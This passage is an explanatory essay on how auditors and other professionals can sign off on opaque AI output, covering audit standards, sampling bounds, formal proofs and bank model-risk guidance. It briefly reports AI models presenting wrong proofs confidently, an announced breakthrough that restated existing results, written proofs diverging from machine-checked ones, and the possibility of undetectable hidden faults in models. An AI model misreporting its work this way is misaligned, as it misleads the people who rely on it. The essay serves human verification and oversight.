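# Reviewing an AI system's analysis to professional standard when its reasoning is not transparent

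## What does reviewing an analysis to a professional standard require?

Accountants, doctors, lawyers, engineers and expert witnesses sign for analysis that other people rely on without repeating it. A bank lends to a company based on its audited accounts, and a builder pours concrete according to an engineer's calculations. This signed professional statement that work meets a stated standard is called an attestation, and the signer is responsible for it. Juniors, outside specialists and software do much of the work, and the signer reviews it.

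Machine-learning systems, which learn from examples instead of following rules a programmer wrote, now do part of this work. Nobody, including the developers, can fully follow how the larger ones get from a given input to an output. A system is called opaque when a reviewer cannot follow how it reached its output. Opacity is awkward for the person who signs off on the work, because reviewers have always been able to ask a colleague how they reached a result. Financial auditing is a useful guide to what review requires, because its standard-setters have set out the requirements in numbered paragraphs.

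### Assurance and evidence

The International Auditing and Assurance Standards Board (IAASB) writes the International Standards on Auditing (ISAs), which national regulators reissue, sometimes with local additions. IAASB's *ISAE 3000 (Revised)* (2013), a companion standard for work other than audits and reviews of past financial results, defines the basic terms. In an assurance engagement, a practitioner gathers evidence to express a conclusion that raises other people's confidence in some information. The conclusion gives either reasonable or limited assurance. For reasonable assurance, the practitioner reduces the risk of a wrong conclusion to an acceptably low level and gives a positive opinion on the information. For limited assurance, the practitioner does less work, accepts more risk, and reports only whether anything came to light that suggests a material misstatement, meaning an error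 or omission big enough to matter to the people relying on the information.

The IAASB also uses "attestation engagement" in a narrower sense than the general one above. In this sense, someone other than the practitioner does the measuring and the practitioner concludes on the result, whereas in a "direct engagement" the practitioner also does the measuring. The distinction can matter when software produces the figures. If the software is a client's system, the practitioner is checking another party's work, but if the practitioner's own firm ran the tool, the measurement is the firm's own and no other party has taken responsibility for it.

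A financial audit aims at reasonable assurance. ISA 500, the standard on audit evidence, ties that level to what the auditor has collected: in the New Zealand edition, XRB's *International Standard on Auditing (New Zealand) 500, Audit Evidence* (2026), the auditor reaches reasonable assurance on obtaining enough good evidence to make audit risk acceptably low. Audit risk is the risk of giving an inappropriate opinion on accounts that contain a material misstatement. Textbooks often write it as a product:

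audit risk = (risk that the accounts contain a material misstatement) × (risk that the auditor's procedures miss it)

If an auditor put the first factor at, for example, 20% and the second at 25%, the audit risk would be 5%. The standard sets no numerical threshold and leaves it to professional judgement whether the risk is low enough, so there is no official error rate for deciding whether a machine-learning tool is acceptable.

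In auditing, enough good evidence is called "sufficient appropriate audit evidence". Sufficiency is the quantity of evidence, and appropriateness is its quality, meaning its relevance to the conclusion and its reliability in supporting it. Higher risk calls for more evidence and better evidence reduces the amount needed, but XRB warns that a larger quantity may not make up for poor quality. For example, a weak tool that reads every document in a company's files gives the auditor more evidence than a sample would, but that evidence may still be poor.

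Auditors get evidence by inspecting records, observing processes, asking third parties for confirmation, recalculating figures, reperforming procedures, analysing trends and relationships, and asking people questions. Asking questions alone is ordinarily not enough to show that there is no material misstatement. Consistent evidence from different sources ordinarily gives more assurance than each item alone. Evidence that contradicts management also counts. If two sources conflict, or the auditor doubts that one is reliable, the auditor has to work out which further procedures would resolve the matter. The auditor must also evaluate whether information from the client is reliable enough for the purpose, where necessary by getting evidence of its accuracy and completeness.

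Under these requirements, the auditor must judge whether the evidence is relevant and reliable, but need not know how every piece of it was produced. The requirements therefore do not rule out opaque tools, but they include no method for judging the reliability of a tool whose workings the auditor cannot follow.

In August 2026, the IAASB (2026) proposed revisions to ISA 500 and two related standards. The revisions would redefine audit evidence for a digital environment and strengthen the requirements for evaluating relevance and reliability. The board chose principles over rules for particular technologies. Comments are open until 15 December 2026, and in its updated work plan the IAASB (2026) schedules the final standards for the last quarter of 2027.

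### What the file has to show

ISA 230, the standard on audit documentation, also requires the auditor to keep a file that would enable "an experienced auditor, having no previous connection with the audit" to understand the work. The Irish regulator's edition, IAASA's *ISA (Ireland) 230 (Updated October 2023), Audit Documentation* (2023), defines this person as someone with practical audit experience and a reasonable understanding of audit processes, the standards and the law, the client's business environment, and the accounting issues of its industry, but does not mention statistics or computer science.

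The experienced auditor must be able to understand from the file the nature, timing and extent of the procedures; the results and the evidence; and the significant matters that came up, the conclusions and the significant professional judgements behind them. Spoken explanations can clarify the file but cannot replace it. The file also records which items the auditor tested, who did the work and when, and who reviewed it. The standard gives the example of a sample that takes every 125th shipping report, starting at number 12345, which anyone with the shipping log could pull again.

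The required documentation is not a full record of the auditor's thinking. IAASA lets auditors leave out notes of incomplete or preliminary thinking, and accepts that documenting every matter considered or judgement made is neither necessary nor practicable. A human auditor's file has therefore always contained gaps between evidence and conclusion, which the reader fills using training they share with the auditor.

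Suppose an opaque tool rates a customer's debt as doubtful. The auditor can easily record which version of the tool was run, on which records and when, along with the ratings and the checks made. Documenting the judgement is harder. If the recoverability of the debt is a significant matter, the file must let the experienced auditor understand the basis for the conclusion, and a note that the tool rated the debt doubtful does not provide one. IAASB defines professional judgement as the application of training, knowledge and experience in making informed decisions, which seems to describe something a person does. On a strict reading, then, the auditor must reach the judgement personally and record the grounds for it. A looser reading would treat the rating as one piece of evidence and the auditor's decision to rely on it as the judgement. The text of ISA 230 does not settle which reading is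 right. Anyone who wants to sign for opaque analysis without redoing it needs something like the looser reading, as well as good grounds for relying on the analysis.

### Relying on a human expert

Auditors already sign off on accounts that contain work they could not have done themselves. For example, an auditor may use an actuary's estimate of a pension liability or a geologist's estimate of the ore in a mine. ISA 620 governs the auditor's use of such experts. The UK edition, FRC's *ISA (UK) 620 (Revised November 2019)* (2019), covers the expert's competence, capabilities and objectivity, the auditor's understanding of the expert's field, the agreement between auditor and expert, and the adequacy of the expert's work.

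*International Standard on Auditing 620 Using the Work of an Auditor's Expert*, as reproduced by Masomo Msingi, requires the auditor to understand the expert's field well enough to determine the nature, scope and objectives of the expert's work and to evaluate whether it is adequate. The evaluation covers the expert's findings and how they fit with other evidence, the significant assumptions and methods, and the source data. An auditor can evaluate an actuary's work in this way without training as an actuary or retracing each step of the actuary's thinking.

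Under the IAASB's (2026) amendments to ISA 620, how far an auditor goes in checking an expert's work depends on the nature of the matter, the risk of material misstatement, the work's importance to the audit, and whether the expert comes under the firm's own quality management. The auditor also considers "knowledge of and experience with previous work performed by that expert", so a track record counts. An auditor who has seen an actuary's estimates hold up for ten years has a reason to trust the next one besides the actuary's explanation.

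ISA 500 has parallel requirements for experts whom the client's management engaged. By its wording, such an expert is "an individual or organisation", which excludes a program whether or not a tool is comparable to a human specialist.

### Output, method and reasoning

These standards conflate three things that a reviewer might examine, and opacity affects each very differently. For example, a valuer might put an office building at £10 million.

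Output review means checking a result against sources, by recalculation or by independent judgement. The reviewer can compare the £10 million valuation with the price of a similar building sold last month, or ask another valuer for a figure, without the first valuer being present.

A reviewer can also examine the valuer's method by asking where the rental data come from, how the valuation model works, how its past valuations compared with later sale prices, and who checks the inputs. Method review can show how well the process performs in general, but a process that performs well still produces some bad valuations.

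The reviewer also has to check the reasoning behind this one figure. If the valuer put the building at £10 million when the one next door sold for £12 million, the valuer may have noticed that the main tenant can leave in a year, or may have typed in the wrong floor area. Comparing the figure with the market might not show which explanation is right, and a good record over hundreds of valuations certainly would not. A figure can also be correct despite bad reasoning, if two mistakes happen to cancel out.

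When an AI system's reasoning is opaque, a reviewer cannot examine it directly. The reviewer can still check the resulting figure and, at least where the system's owner allows it, the process around that figure. Whether a professional may sign then depends on how much of the assurance normally drawn from the reasoning the reviewer can get in other ways.

### Where opacity comes from

Different kinds of opacity need quite different remedies. In *How the Machine 'Thinks'* (2016), the sociologist Jenna Burrell distinguished three. The first is secrecy, where a company or a state keeps the workings of its system to itself. The second is a lack of technical skill, since most people cannot read code. The third comes from the scale and form of the computation, because a machine-learning system optimises over a very large number of variables at once, in a way that does not match the steps or concepts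 of human reasoning.

A confidentiality agreement can deal with secrecy. Training staff or hiring a specialist, the latter much as ISA 620 envisages, can deal with a lack of skill. Neither helps with the scale and form of a model's reasoning, which even a skilled reviewer with full access can't follow. An audit firm that rents a language model from a developer will often face all three problems, and can easily spend a long negotiation removing the secrecy without solving the problem of scale and form.

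Philosophers of science had met this last difficulty earlier, in computer simulations. Later writers start from the definition in Humphreys (2009), *The philosophical novelty of computer simulation methods*. A process is epistemically opaque to a person X at time *t* if X does not know, at *t*, all of its epistemically relevant elements, roughly the ones that bear on whether its result is justified. It is *essentially* opaque to X if X could not know all of these elements, given the kind of being X is.

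This definition makes opacity relative to a person and a time. A process is opaque to someone who is unaware of even one relevant element, so by that test the actuary's work is opaque to nearly every auditor. Much therefore depends on which elements count as relevant. Humphreys allows that this varies with the kind of process, and notes an old dispute over whether the user of a scientific instrument must know what happens between input and output to trust the display.

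Humphreys argues for essential opacity on the grounds that most simulations are too fast and complex for any person or group to reproduce or understand the computation in practice. This is a weaker claim than the definition requires, which is that doing so be impossible. He grants that the opacity would disappear if mathematicians found exact solutions to equations that now need a simulation. Even opacity of scale and form can therefore depend on the tools available at the time.

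Later work treats opacity as a matter of degree. San Pedro's *Degrees of Epistemic Opacity* defends a graded version of Humphreys's concept. Claus Beisbart proposes that a method is opaque to the degree that humans find it difficult to know and understand why its outcomes arise. A graded concept suits professional review better than an all-or-nothing one, because auditors never know every element of what they review, and the standards require only that they know enough. Beisbart's definition also covers the case of the valuer's reviewer, who lacked the reason for one particular figure.

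### What happens inside a language model

A neural network is a long chain of simple arithmetic. Each layer takes a list of numbers, multiplies them by other numbers called weights, adds up the products, applies a fixed function to each sum, and passes the results to the next layer, which has its own weights. During training, a program repeatedly compares the network's outputs with the desired ones and adjusts every weight slightly in the direction that reduces the error. A language model is a large neural network for text. It breaks a document into short pieces called tokens, turns each into a list of numbers, and runs them through many layers, which also mix information between tokens so that "not" in one place can affect "refundable" in another. The model then computes a probability for every token that could come next. The system picks one, adds it to the text, and repeats the whole calculation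 until the answer is complete.

A reviewer who has the model's weights could in principle check every multiplication. If the model has, say, 100 billion weights, reading one per second would take about 3,200 years. Processing a contract of 5,000 tokens would take about a million billion arithmetic operations, assuming roughly two operations per weight per token. The main obstacle, however, is that the weights are unlabeled and none of them stands for a rule such as "a right of return delays revenue". Each weight contributes to a great many unrelated outputs, and its effect depends on the values of the others. The weights are also the same for every contract, so a reviewer could not learn from them alone why the model treated one contract differently from another. Reading them all would give the reviewer a complete description of the computation, but not the kind of reason that belongs in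 an audit file.

### An example: 10,000 sales contracts

The rest of this discussion uses an invented case. An audit firm has a client with 10,000 sales contracts, some of which contain a clause that changes when the client may book the revenue. For instance, a customer's right to reject the goods after delivery can move the revenue into a later period. Nobody knows in advance how many contracts have such a clause. The firm's language-model tool reads all 10,000 and flags 300. A manager at the firm must sign that the 300 contain such a clause and that the other 9,700 do not.

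## How much can a reviewer establish by checking the output alone?

The manager in the contract example can start reviewing the tool's results without knowing how it works. The manager can trace a result to its source by opening a flagged contract and looking for the clause. If the tool has also calculated how much revenue moves to a later period, the manager can recalculate that amount from the price and the dates. A colleague who has not seen the tool's answers can sort the same contracts from scratch, which auditors call reperformance. If there are too many results to check individually, the manager can apply any of these checks to a random sample and use it to draw conclusions about the rest.

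Running the same tool again is a poor substitute for reperformance. A tool that applies the wrong meaning of "acceptance" will probably do so again, so two matching runs show little more than consistency.

### The 300 flagged contracts and the other 9,700

Tracing is enough to check the flagged contracts, even if the manager can't see the tool's reasoning. Reading all 300 at, say, 20 minutes each takes 100 hours, after which the manager knows which flags were false alarms.

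Missed contracts are harder, because they sit unmarked among the other 9,700. Reading all of those would take more than 3,200 hours and make the tool pointless. Suppose instead that the manager draws 300 of them at random, reads them, and finds no clause in any. Let N be the number of unflagged contracts, n the number read, and K the unknown number that the tool missed. Any particular missed contract lands in the sample with probability n/N, so it stays out with probability 1 − n/N. The probability that all K stay out, which leaves the sample clean, is about (1 − n/N)^K. To rule out K misses at 95% confidence, the manager needs

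(1 − n/N)^K ≤ 0.05, which means K ≥ ln 0.05 / ln(1 − n/N)

With n = 300 and N = 9,700, the right-hand side is 95.4. If the tool had missed 96 contracts or more, a clean sample would turn up less than one time in 20, so the manager can reasonably rule that out. About 95 misses remain possible. (The formula treats the missed contracts as landing in the sample independently of each other. The exact calculation lowers the limit by one contract.)

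Solving for n instead gives the sample size needed to rule out a given number of misses or more. For 10 or more, n must be at least 9,700 × (1 − 0.05^(1/10)), or about 2,500 contracts.

| Unflagged contracts read, all clean | Misses still possible at 95% confidence | Share of the clauses the tool found, in that worst case |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 289 | 51% |
| 300 | 95 | 76% |
| 600 | 46 | 87% |
| 1,000 | 27 | 92% |
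| 2,500 | 10 | 97% |
| 5,000 | 4 | 99% |

The last column assumes that all 300 flags are right. Even with a clean sample of 300, the tool could still have missed almost a quarter of the contracts it was supposed to find.

A simpler calculation works when the sample is small compared with the population. If a share p of the unflagged contracts are misses, a sample of n is clean with probability (1 − p)^n. Since ln 0.05 is close to −3, this falls to 5% when p is about 3/n. The "rule of three" therefore puts the highest plausible error rate after n clean results at about 3/n. For 300 contracts that is 1%, or 97 of the 9,700. The size of the population hardly affects the rate, so after a clean sample of 300 from a million contracts, the highest plausible rate would also be about 1%, or 10,000 contracts.

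If the sample contains one miss, the best estimate is that the tool missed about 32 of the 9,700, and the upper limit rises to about 150. All these figures assume that the reader always recognises the clause, but real readers make mistakes. If the reader recognises it only four times in five, there could be about 120 misses even after a clean sample of 300.

Instead of reading contracts at random, the manager can read all of the largest ones, where a miss would matter most, and search the rest for words like "reject" and "return". This often finds errors faster, but the formula applies only to contracts drawn at random, so the manager can't calculate a confidence level from a targeted search that finds nothing.

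If the manager's statement that the other 9,700 contracts contain no such clause is taken literally, no practical sample can support it. Ruling out even a single miss at 95% confidence would require checking 9,215 of them. A sample can support a statement with a tolerance, such as "fewer than 10 contain the clause". Under the ISAs, the test is material misstatement, so a tolerance is acceptable in principle. Whether this one is small enough depends on how much revenue ten contracts could shift.

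### Answers that are easy to check

Sampling takes a lot of work because an unflagged contract comes with nothing to check. Other results come with checkable support, which is material that lets a reviewer verify a result without knowing how it was found. For example, if a program reports that 8,051 is 83 times 97, a reviewer can confirm this with one multiplication, even if the program guessed the factors.

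Manuel Blum and Sampath Kannan developed a general theory of checking a program's answers in *Designing Programs That Check Their Work* (1989). Their checker takes a program and one input, and may also run the program on other inputs. With very high probability, it must accept the program's answer if the program is correct on every input, and report a bug if the answer for this one input is wrong. The program may still be wrong on other inputs, but that is acceptable to someone who signs for particular results and not for the tool.

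One example of checking a negative answer involves a program that claims two networks of points and lines are different, however their points are labeled. The checker secretly picks one of the two at random, scrambles its labels, and asks the program whether the result matches the first network. If the networks are different, a correct program always answers correctly. If they are the same, its answers can match the checker's picks only by chance, and the probability of that happening in all of 20 rounds is about one in a million. No comparable test is known for showing that a contract lacks a clause.

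A formal proof is the most fully checkable kind of support for a claim. Every step follows from earlier ones by a fixed rule, so a small program can check the whole proof. The reviewer has to trust that program, but not the person or machine that found the proof.

Mathematicians took up formal proofs partly because nobody could check some proofs by hand. In 1976 Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken proved that four colours are enough to colour any map so that neighbouring countries differ. They reduced the problem to nearly 2,000 configurations and had a computer work through them. Some mathematicians objected that no human could check the whole argument. Georges Gonthier removed most of that worry in 2005 with a formal proof that also covered the computer's part.

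The Kepler conjecture holds that no arrangement of equal spheres is denser than a grocer's pyramid of oranges. In 1998, Thomas Hales announced a proof that relied on large computer calculations. The *Annals of Mathematics*, a leading journal, gave it to a panel of a dozen referees, who reported after several years that they were 99% certain it was correct but could not certify all of the calculations. The journal published it in 2005 anyway. Hales wanted greater certainty, so he started a project called Flyspeck to write a formal proof, which he and his collaborators finished in 2014.

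### AI-written mathematics

Language models can now write formal proofs, usually in Lean, a programming language with a built-in proof checker. Its kernel, a small core program, accepts a proof only if every step follows.

Proofs in ordinary prose are much weaker support, because models write wrong proofs as confidently as correct ones. First Proof is a set of ten unpublished research problems from early 2026. According to The Sociable's *OpenAI submitted models to the hardest math test yet for AI*, the organisers found that AI systems confidently produced proofs for all ten, but only two held up under expert review. OpenAI also attempted the problems with a newer model. *A Human Audit of OpenAIs AI-Generated Mathematical Proofs* (2026) recounts that the company first considered one of its proofs likely to be correct, then reassessed it after experts criticised it.

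On 6 October 2026, OpenAI published 722 mathematical manuscripts written largely by an unreleased model. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model* reports that they fall into 372 families of related results and came from an evaluation on roughly 4,000 problems. About 42% of the main results came with a Lean proof, according to Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026).

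OpenAI withdrew three of the manuscripts the next day. Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) reports that a sign error had invalidated an argument in one and a construction that the other two depended on. Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026) reports that the company also revised 14 others, repairing proofs and correcting claims. The blogger thezvi notes in *New Math from OpenAI* that the three withdrawn manuscripts came from a cluster without Lean proofs. This is consistent with formal checking catching such mistakes, but a single sign error is weak evidence. Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, told reporters that he expects most of the results to be correct or fixable. Infobae adds that he also expects errors in some proofs and is concerned about the more than half without a Lean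 proof.

Later that month OpenAI claimed a proof concerning Yang–Mills theory, a mathematical framework in physics, but gave the 1,147 pages to a committee of five physicists instead of publishing them. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI's approach to mathematics does not add up* reports that the committee wants to be convinced the proof is correct before releasing it. Outside reviewers cannot check the proof until then.

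### What a machine-checked proof leaves to people

The kernel confirms that a proof establishes the statement written in Lean, but someone still has to confirm that this is the statement in the manuscript. *LeanReviewBench* (Qiu, Shen and colleagues, 2026) points out that one manuscript in OpenAI's collection requires a two-dimensional simplicial complex (a shape built from triangles), while the Lean version omits that requirement. OpenAI acknowledges the omission in its documentation. *What Has Actually Been Proved?* (2026) describes a cruder problem, in which Lean accepts a whole project although its central theorem depends on a step marked "sorry", the placeholder for a missing proof. A program can search for placeholders, but a reader has to compare the meaning of the Lean statement with the manuscript's.

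Mismatches between Lean statements and the results they are meant to express are fairly common. The system described in *Paper2Lean* (2026) translated results from 20 research papers into Lean and proved them. Four experts compared the Lean statements with the papers and judged 473 of 494 to be faithful. Lean had also accepted the proofs of the other 21. Mathematicians make such mistakes too when they write the statements by hand. For *A dataset of formalised theorem statements from the Annals of Mathematics* (2026), Browning, Ledvinka and colleagues wrote 50 statements over ten months and reviewed each in depth. AI models that later audited the files found mistakes in 11 of the 50, and missing assumptions in the published papers behind another 7. The two error rates, about 4% and 22%, come from quite different material, so they are little evidence of which approach is safer, but both are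 too high to justify skipping the comparison with the paper.

Models can help with this comparison, but they aren't yet reliable enough to do it alone. Qiu and colleagues tested six models on 197 cases from real Lean projects, and the best, an OpenAI model, judged 82.7% correctly. That score partly measures agreement between two models from the same company, because another OpenAI model, GPT-6 Astra, proposed the reference answers, and a person decided only the cases GPT-6 Astra was unsure about.

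Kallel and El Louadi (2026), in *Verification abundance, adjudication scarcity*, argue that no machine could ever fully check whether a formal statement matches an informal question. To compare the two mechanically, one would first have to write the question formally, and then somebody would have to judge whether that version was faithful. They seem right that the checking has to end in human judgment, but the 11 mistakes that Browning and colleagues had overlooked suggest that machines can be useful before that point.

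In August 2026, OpenAI published an earlier set of ten results. OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* reports that the model itself wrote the Lean proofs. Kallel and El Louadi counted 20.6 megabytes of proof and 55.6 kilobytes of statements, so a reviewer needs to read less than 0.3% of the material. But the statements contain 218 custom definitions where they could have used ones that Lean's community had already vetted, and a specialist would have to check each of them. The project's records list the work as "agent-reviewed", meaning that another model reviewed it.

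One of the ten results, a counterexample to a conjecture by Alain Connes, was still in dispute four weeks later. Critics claimed that the groups in it fail a condition the conjecture requires. But Kallel and El Louadi themselves report that the Lean statement includes that condition in its standard form. If so, the kernel had already checked the disputed point, and the argument may have continued because so few people could read the file.

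A question of this kind arose even about Flyspeck. Kallel and El Louadi relay an observation that its bound on packing density contains an error term with a constant that may differ between packings, while the intended statement has a single constant for all of them. The difference looks harmless for the usual form of the conjecture, because the error term vanishes for each packing as the region grows. A reader still had to notice it, because the kernel accepts either version.

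A written proof can also differ from the Lean proof even when both reach the same conclusion. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026), in *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*, gave a chatbot a flawed proof that x³ − x² − x + 1 is never negative for x ≥ −1. The proof factorised the expression as (x − 1)(x + 1)² instead of (x − 1)²(x + 1). When they asked for the argument in Lean, the chatbot returned a correct proof with the right factors, and Lean accepted it.

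Bastounis and colleagues found the same kind of mismatch in OpenAI's September 2026 proof about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe the motion of fluids. For example, the paper bounds one quantity using four extra derivatives where the Lean version needs five. They do not claim that the written proof is wrong. Hansen thinks the Lean code does contain a solution, Hindustan Times reports, and OpenAI says its models may have produced two distinct proofs. The theorem is therefore better supported than the paper about it. In a professional setting the client receives the paper, so the signer needs someone to check its wording against whatever the machine checked.

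A valid proof also does not establish that a result is new. In 2025 an OpenAI manager announced that GPT-5 had solved ten open problems, but it had found existing solutions in the literature (The Decoder, *Leading OpenAI researcher announced a GPT-5 math breakthrough that never happened*).

### Code, citations and estimates

Some applied work can use formal proofs too. The system *KAPPA* (2026) checks the proofs in statistics papers with Lean. In the uncorrected versions of three published papers, it found every error that the journals later corrected. The case studies cover only seven papers, too few to estimate an error rate. When a verdict is conditional, KAPPA's report lists every input that a person still has to check, a practice auditors might want to copy.

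Most professional analysis has no formal proof, but a program that anyone can rerun is often a good second best. Suppose the language model writes a short script that assigns revenue to periods from the delivery date, the acceptance period and the price. The reviewer can read the script, run it, and test it on a few contracts worked out by hand, so the model's reasons for writing it that way no longer matter much. Rerunning it confirms only that the figures follow from the script and the data, so the reviewer still has to check that the script applies the right accounting rule and that the dates are correct. The firm could also have the model extract only the dates and wording and use ordinary code for the rest, so that only the extraction needs sampling.

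Citations to sources are weaker evidence that a conclusion is correct. If the tool flags a contract and quotes clause 14.2, the reviewer can find the clause in a minute. But the conclusion may be wrong even if the quotation is accurate, for example because a later amendment deleted the clause. A reviewer who checks only the cited page would miss the amendment.

The firm could also make the unflagged contracts faster to check by having the tool quote any passages on delivery, acceptance and returns from every contract. If reading the quotations takes two minutes instead of 20, a sample of 2,500 takes about 83 hours instead of 833. But the tool might leave out a passage that matters, so the manager would still have to read some contracts in full to see how often that happens.

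Forecasts and valuations are the hardest to check, because there is no answer to compare them with when the professional signs. A reviewer can recalculate a £10 million office valuation from the stated rent and yield, but if a second valuer says £11 million, either figure might be reasonable. These checks can establish only that the valuation lies within a plausible range, which is sometimes wider than the error that would matter to a lender.

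A reviewer learns little about a single rating by waiting for the outcome. If a tool gives a customer a 30% chance of defaulting, neither a default nor a repayment shows that the rating was wrong. With 1,000 customers rated at 30%, a reviewer could check whether about 300 default, but that tests the method over many cases (validation) and doesn't show whether the rating for this customer was sound.

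### Omissions, shared errors and rare failures

Output checks work best on things that are in the output. The manager could sample for missed contracts only because the firm had a list of all 10,000. If the client left 200 contracts out of the folder, or agreed changes to some of them by email, sampling the folder would not reveal it. There is no list of the points that a legal memo or a medical report should cover, so the reviewer has to think of any missing ones independently, which means redoing a good part of the work.

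Reperformance can fail because two analyses can go wrong in the same way. Suppose a second tool flags 290 contracts, 280 of which the first tool also flagged, and that all the flags are right. The first tool found 280 of the second tool's 290, or 97%. If the tools err independently, the first tool's 300 flags are about 97% of all the contracts with the clause, which puts the total at about 311. Together the tools found 310, so they seem to have missed about one. But if another 40 contracts have the clause in a scanned appendix that neither tool can read, the calculation gives the same result and the estimate is too low by 40.

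Independence is hard to get even when people work separately. John Knight and Nancy Leveson (1986) had 27 programs written independently to the same specification and ran them on a million test cases. The programs failed on the same inputs far more often than independent errors would explain. Two language models trained on much the same text might well be even less independent. In a small example of a shared cause, the three manuscripts that OpenAI withdrew all failed because of one sign error, so a reviewer who counted them as three separate confirmations of the same approach would have been badly misled.

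Testing cannot, in practice, show that failures are extremely rare. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993), Ricky Butler and George Finelli considered aircraft software that must fail less than once in a billion hours. By the rule of three, showing this at 95% confidence takes three billion hours without a failure, or about 340,000 years on one machine. Running several different programs and taking a vote does not avoid the problem, because showing that the programs rarely fail together takes just as much testing.

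Bev Littlewood and Lorenzo Strigini similarly showed in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems* (1993) that if we start with no particular view about a system's reliability, and it then runs for some period without failing, it has only about an even chance of getting through another period of the same length. By the same reasoning, a contract tool that has handled 2,500 contracts perfectly has roughly even odds of handling the next 2,500 perfectly.

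An audit seldom needs an error rate as low as one in a billion, and a few thousand clean results are enough to support a rate of one in a thousand. But errors differ in size. If one unusual contract accounts for a third of the client's revenue, a low average error rate gives little assurance, and the manager should read that contract.

A sample also supports conclusions only about the population it came from. If the client buys a German company next year, the tool will have to read contracts in another language and under another legal system, and this year's clean sample won't show how well it reads them. The same is true if the developer updates the model, or if a customer words a contract to mislead it. Cryptographers have also proved, under standard assumptions, that someone can hide a fault in a model that no feasible amount of testing its inputs and outputs would reveal.

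## Can validating the method stand in for following the reasoning?

Checking a sample of this year's contracts makes no use of what the firm already knows about the tool. The firm may have run it for a dozen other clients, and could also test it on contracts whose contents are known. If the tool reliably finds the clause in those, the manager has some reason to trust it with the new client without learning how it reads a contract. Validation means testing a system on cases with known answers to establish how often and where it errs. It is the core of method review, and banks have decades of practice at it because they have long used statistical models to make lending decisions.

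### How banks validate a model

A credit model might use an applicant's income, debts and payment history to estimate the probability that the applicant defaults within a year. If the estimates are too low, the bank charges too little interest and finds out only when the loans go bad. In April 2011 the Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, issued joint guidance on this "model risk". The guidance is usually known by its Federal Reserve number, SR 11-7. The Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation adopted it in 2017, according to the OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026). On 17 April 2026 the three agencies replaced it with SR 26-2, the Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026).

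A validator usually starts with conceptual soundness, the step closest to following the reasoning. This means checking whether the design makes sense, including the assumptions, the choice of data and the developers' own tests. If the credit model is a formula with ten variables, the validator can read it and object that, say, a higher income raises the predicted risk. A neural network has no such formula. The agencies allow substitutes at this step, writing that evaluating the theoretical construction may suit some models, while "interpretability measures or benchmarking to other models" may be more practical for others. Benchmarking here means running a second model on the same applicants and investigating where the two disagree.

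The validator also looks at the quality and relevance of the data. A bank has repayment records only for the applicants it accepted, so a model trained on those records has no data on whether the rejected applicants would have repaid. Developers test the model on customers left out of the training data ("out-of-sample") and on customers from a later period ("out-of-time"). A model built on data from 2015 to 2019 could do well on other customers from those years but badly on customers from 2020.

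Outcomes analysis compares predictions with what happened. For the 1,000 customers rated at 30%, chance alone would explain from about 270 to 330 defaults, but 400 would mean the model is wrong. A model that gave every customer the same 30% could pass this test and still be useless for deciding whom to lend to, so validators also check how well a model ranks customers. A common measure is the AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen defaulter gets a higher risk score than a randomly chosen non-defaulter. Guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect ranking scores 1.

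Validation generally comes before first use, and monitoring continues afterwards because products, customers and markets change. The agencies expect "effective challenge" throughout, meaning critical analysis by experts who know enough to find the problems, are independent enough to report them, and have enough standing in the bank to get the model changed. A validator whom the head of lending can simply overrule does not meet the last condition, even if the analysis is good.

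The Federal Reserve acknowledges that material risk can remain even after rigorous validation, and that a sound model can be dangerous if misapplied. The agencies therefore advise users to supplement a model's output with other analysis.

### Generative AI is outside the guidance

SR 26-2 is mainly for banks with more than $30 billion in assets, and it is not binding. Supervisors will not criticize a bank solely for departing from it, but they can still act on unsafe practices or violations of law. The law firm Sullivan & Cromwell lists both points among the main changes from 2011, along with a narrower definition of "model".

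A footnote in the guidance matters more for a reviewer of language-model output. It excludes generative AI, which produces text or other content, and agentic AI, which takes actions, because they are "novel and rapidly evolving". Banks should use their general risk management to decide what controls such tools need. The most developed official account of model validation in American banking therefore does not cover the contract tool, even by analogy. The exclusion may be less complete in practice. CNA's *Exclusive-US bank regulators ramp up scrutiny of AI use at financial companies* reported in June 2026, citing unnamed sources, that supervisors were relying on existing frameworks, including model risk management, to examine banks' use of AI.

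In April the agencies said they would issue a request for information on banks' use of AI, including generative and agentic systems, "in the near future". It seems not to have appeared by late 2026. In June, CNA still described it as planned. In mid-November, Steptoe's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework For AI And Autonomous Agents In Banking* (2026) listed the April guidance and a framework from state bank supervisors as regulatory background, but no such request.

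On 4 November, the OCC (2026) published a framework for its own examiners. It creates no new requirements and, following an executive order of October 2026, refers to AI as "super intelligence". Its main idea is that controls, including independent validation, could increase with the consequences of a failure. Steptoe points out that the OCC recognises that validating a system once may not be enough if its outputs vary between runs, or if updates, prompts or a vendor's changes alter its behaviour. Explainability is one of seven factors in the suggested risk rating, along with others such as reversibility and autonomy, so an examiner could accept an opaque system where a mistake is easy to undo.

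The OCC also suggests that banks state a system's permitted use in testable terms. According to Mayer Brown's *The OCC's Supervisory Framework For "Super Intelligence"* (2026), activity outside the approved purpose may count as a control failure even when the result looks reasonable. This makes sense if the reliance rests on validation. If the audit firm validated its tool on sales contracts and a manager then runs it on leases, the answers may all be right, but the firm has no evidence of that from its study.

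India's central bank has gone further in accepting substitutes. Kumari (2026), in *RBI eases third-party model validation norms, sets additional AI safeguards*, reports that lenders who can't see inside a supplier's model may test its outputs against benchmarks, compare its past predictions with outcomes, and check that the outputs are stable and robust. For generative models, the bank also wants human oversight and verification of outputs. Mint's *RBI makes bank boards accountable for AI model risks, allows more flexibility* adds that the central bank did not set a uniform validation standard or a timeline, and that lenders remain accountable for the results of models they buy.

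### What a study of the contract tool would need

These documents don't cover how the audit firm should validate its tool, but the general principles are well known. Suppose the firm collects 2,000 contracts from past audits. Two experienced people read each one separately, and a third settles their disagreements. They find the clause in 200. The tool finds 190 of those 200 (95%) and wrongly flags 18 of the other 1,800 (1%).

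The manager could combine this with the output checks. If the manager has read the 300 flagged contracts and confirmed them all, the likely total is

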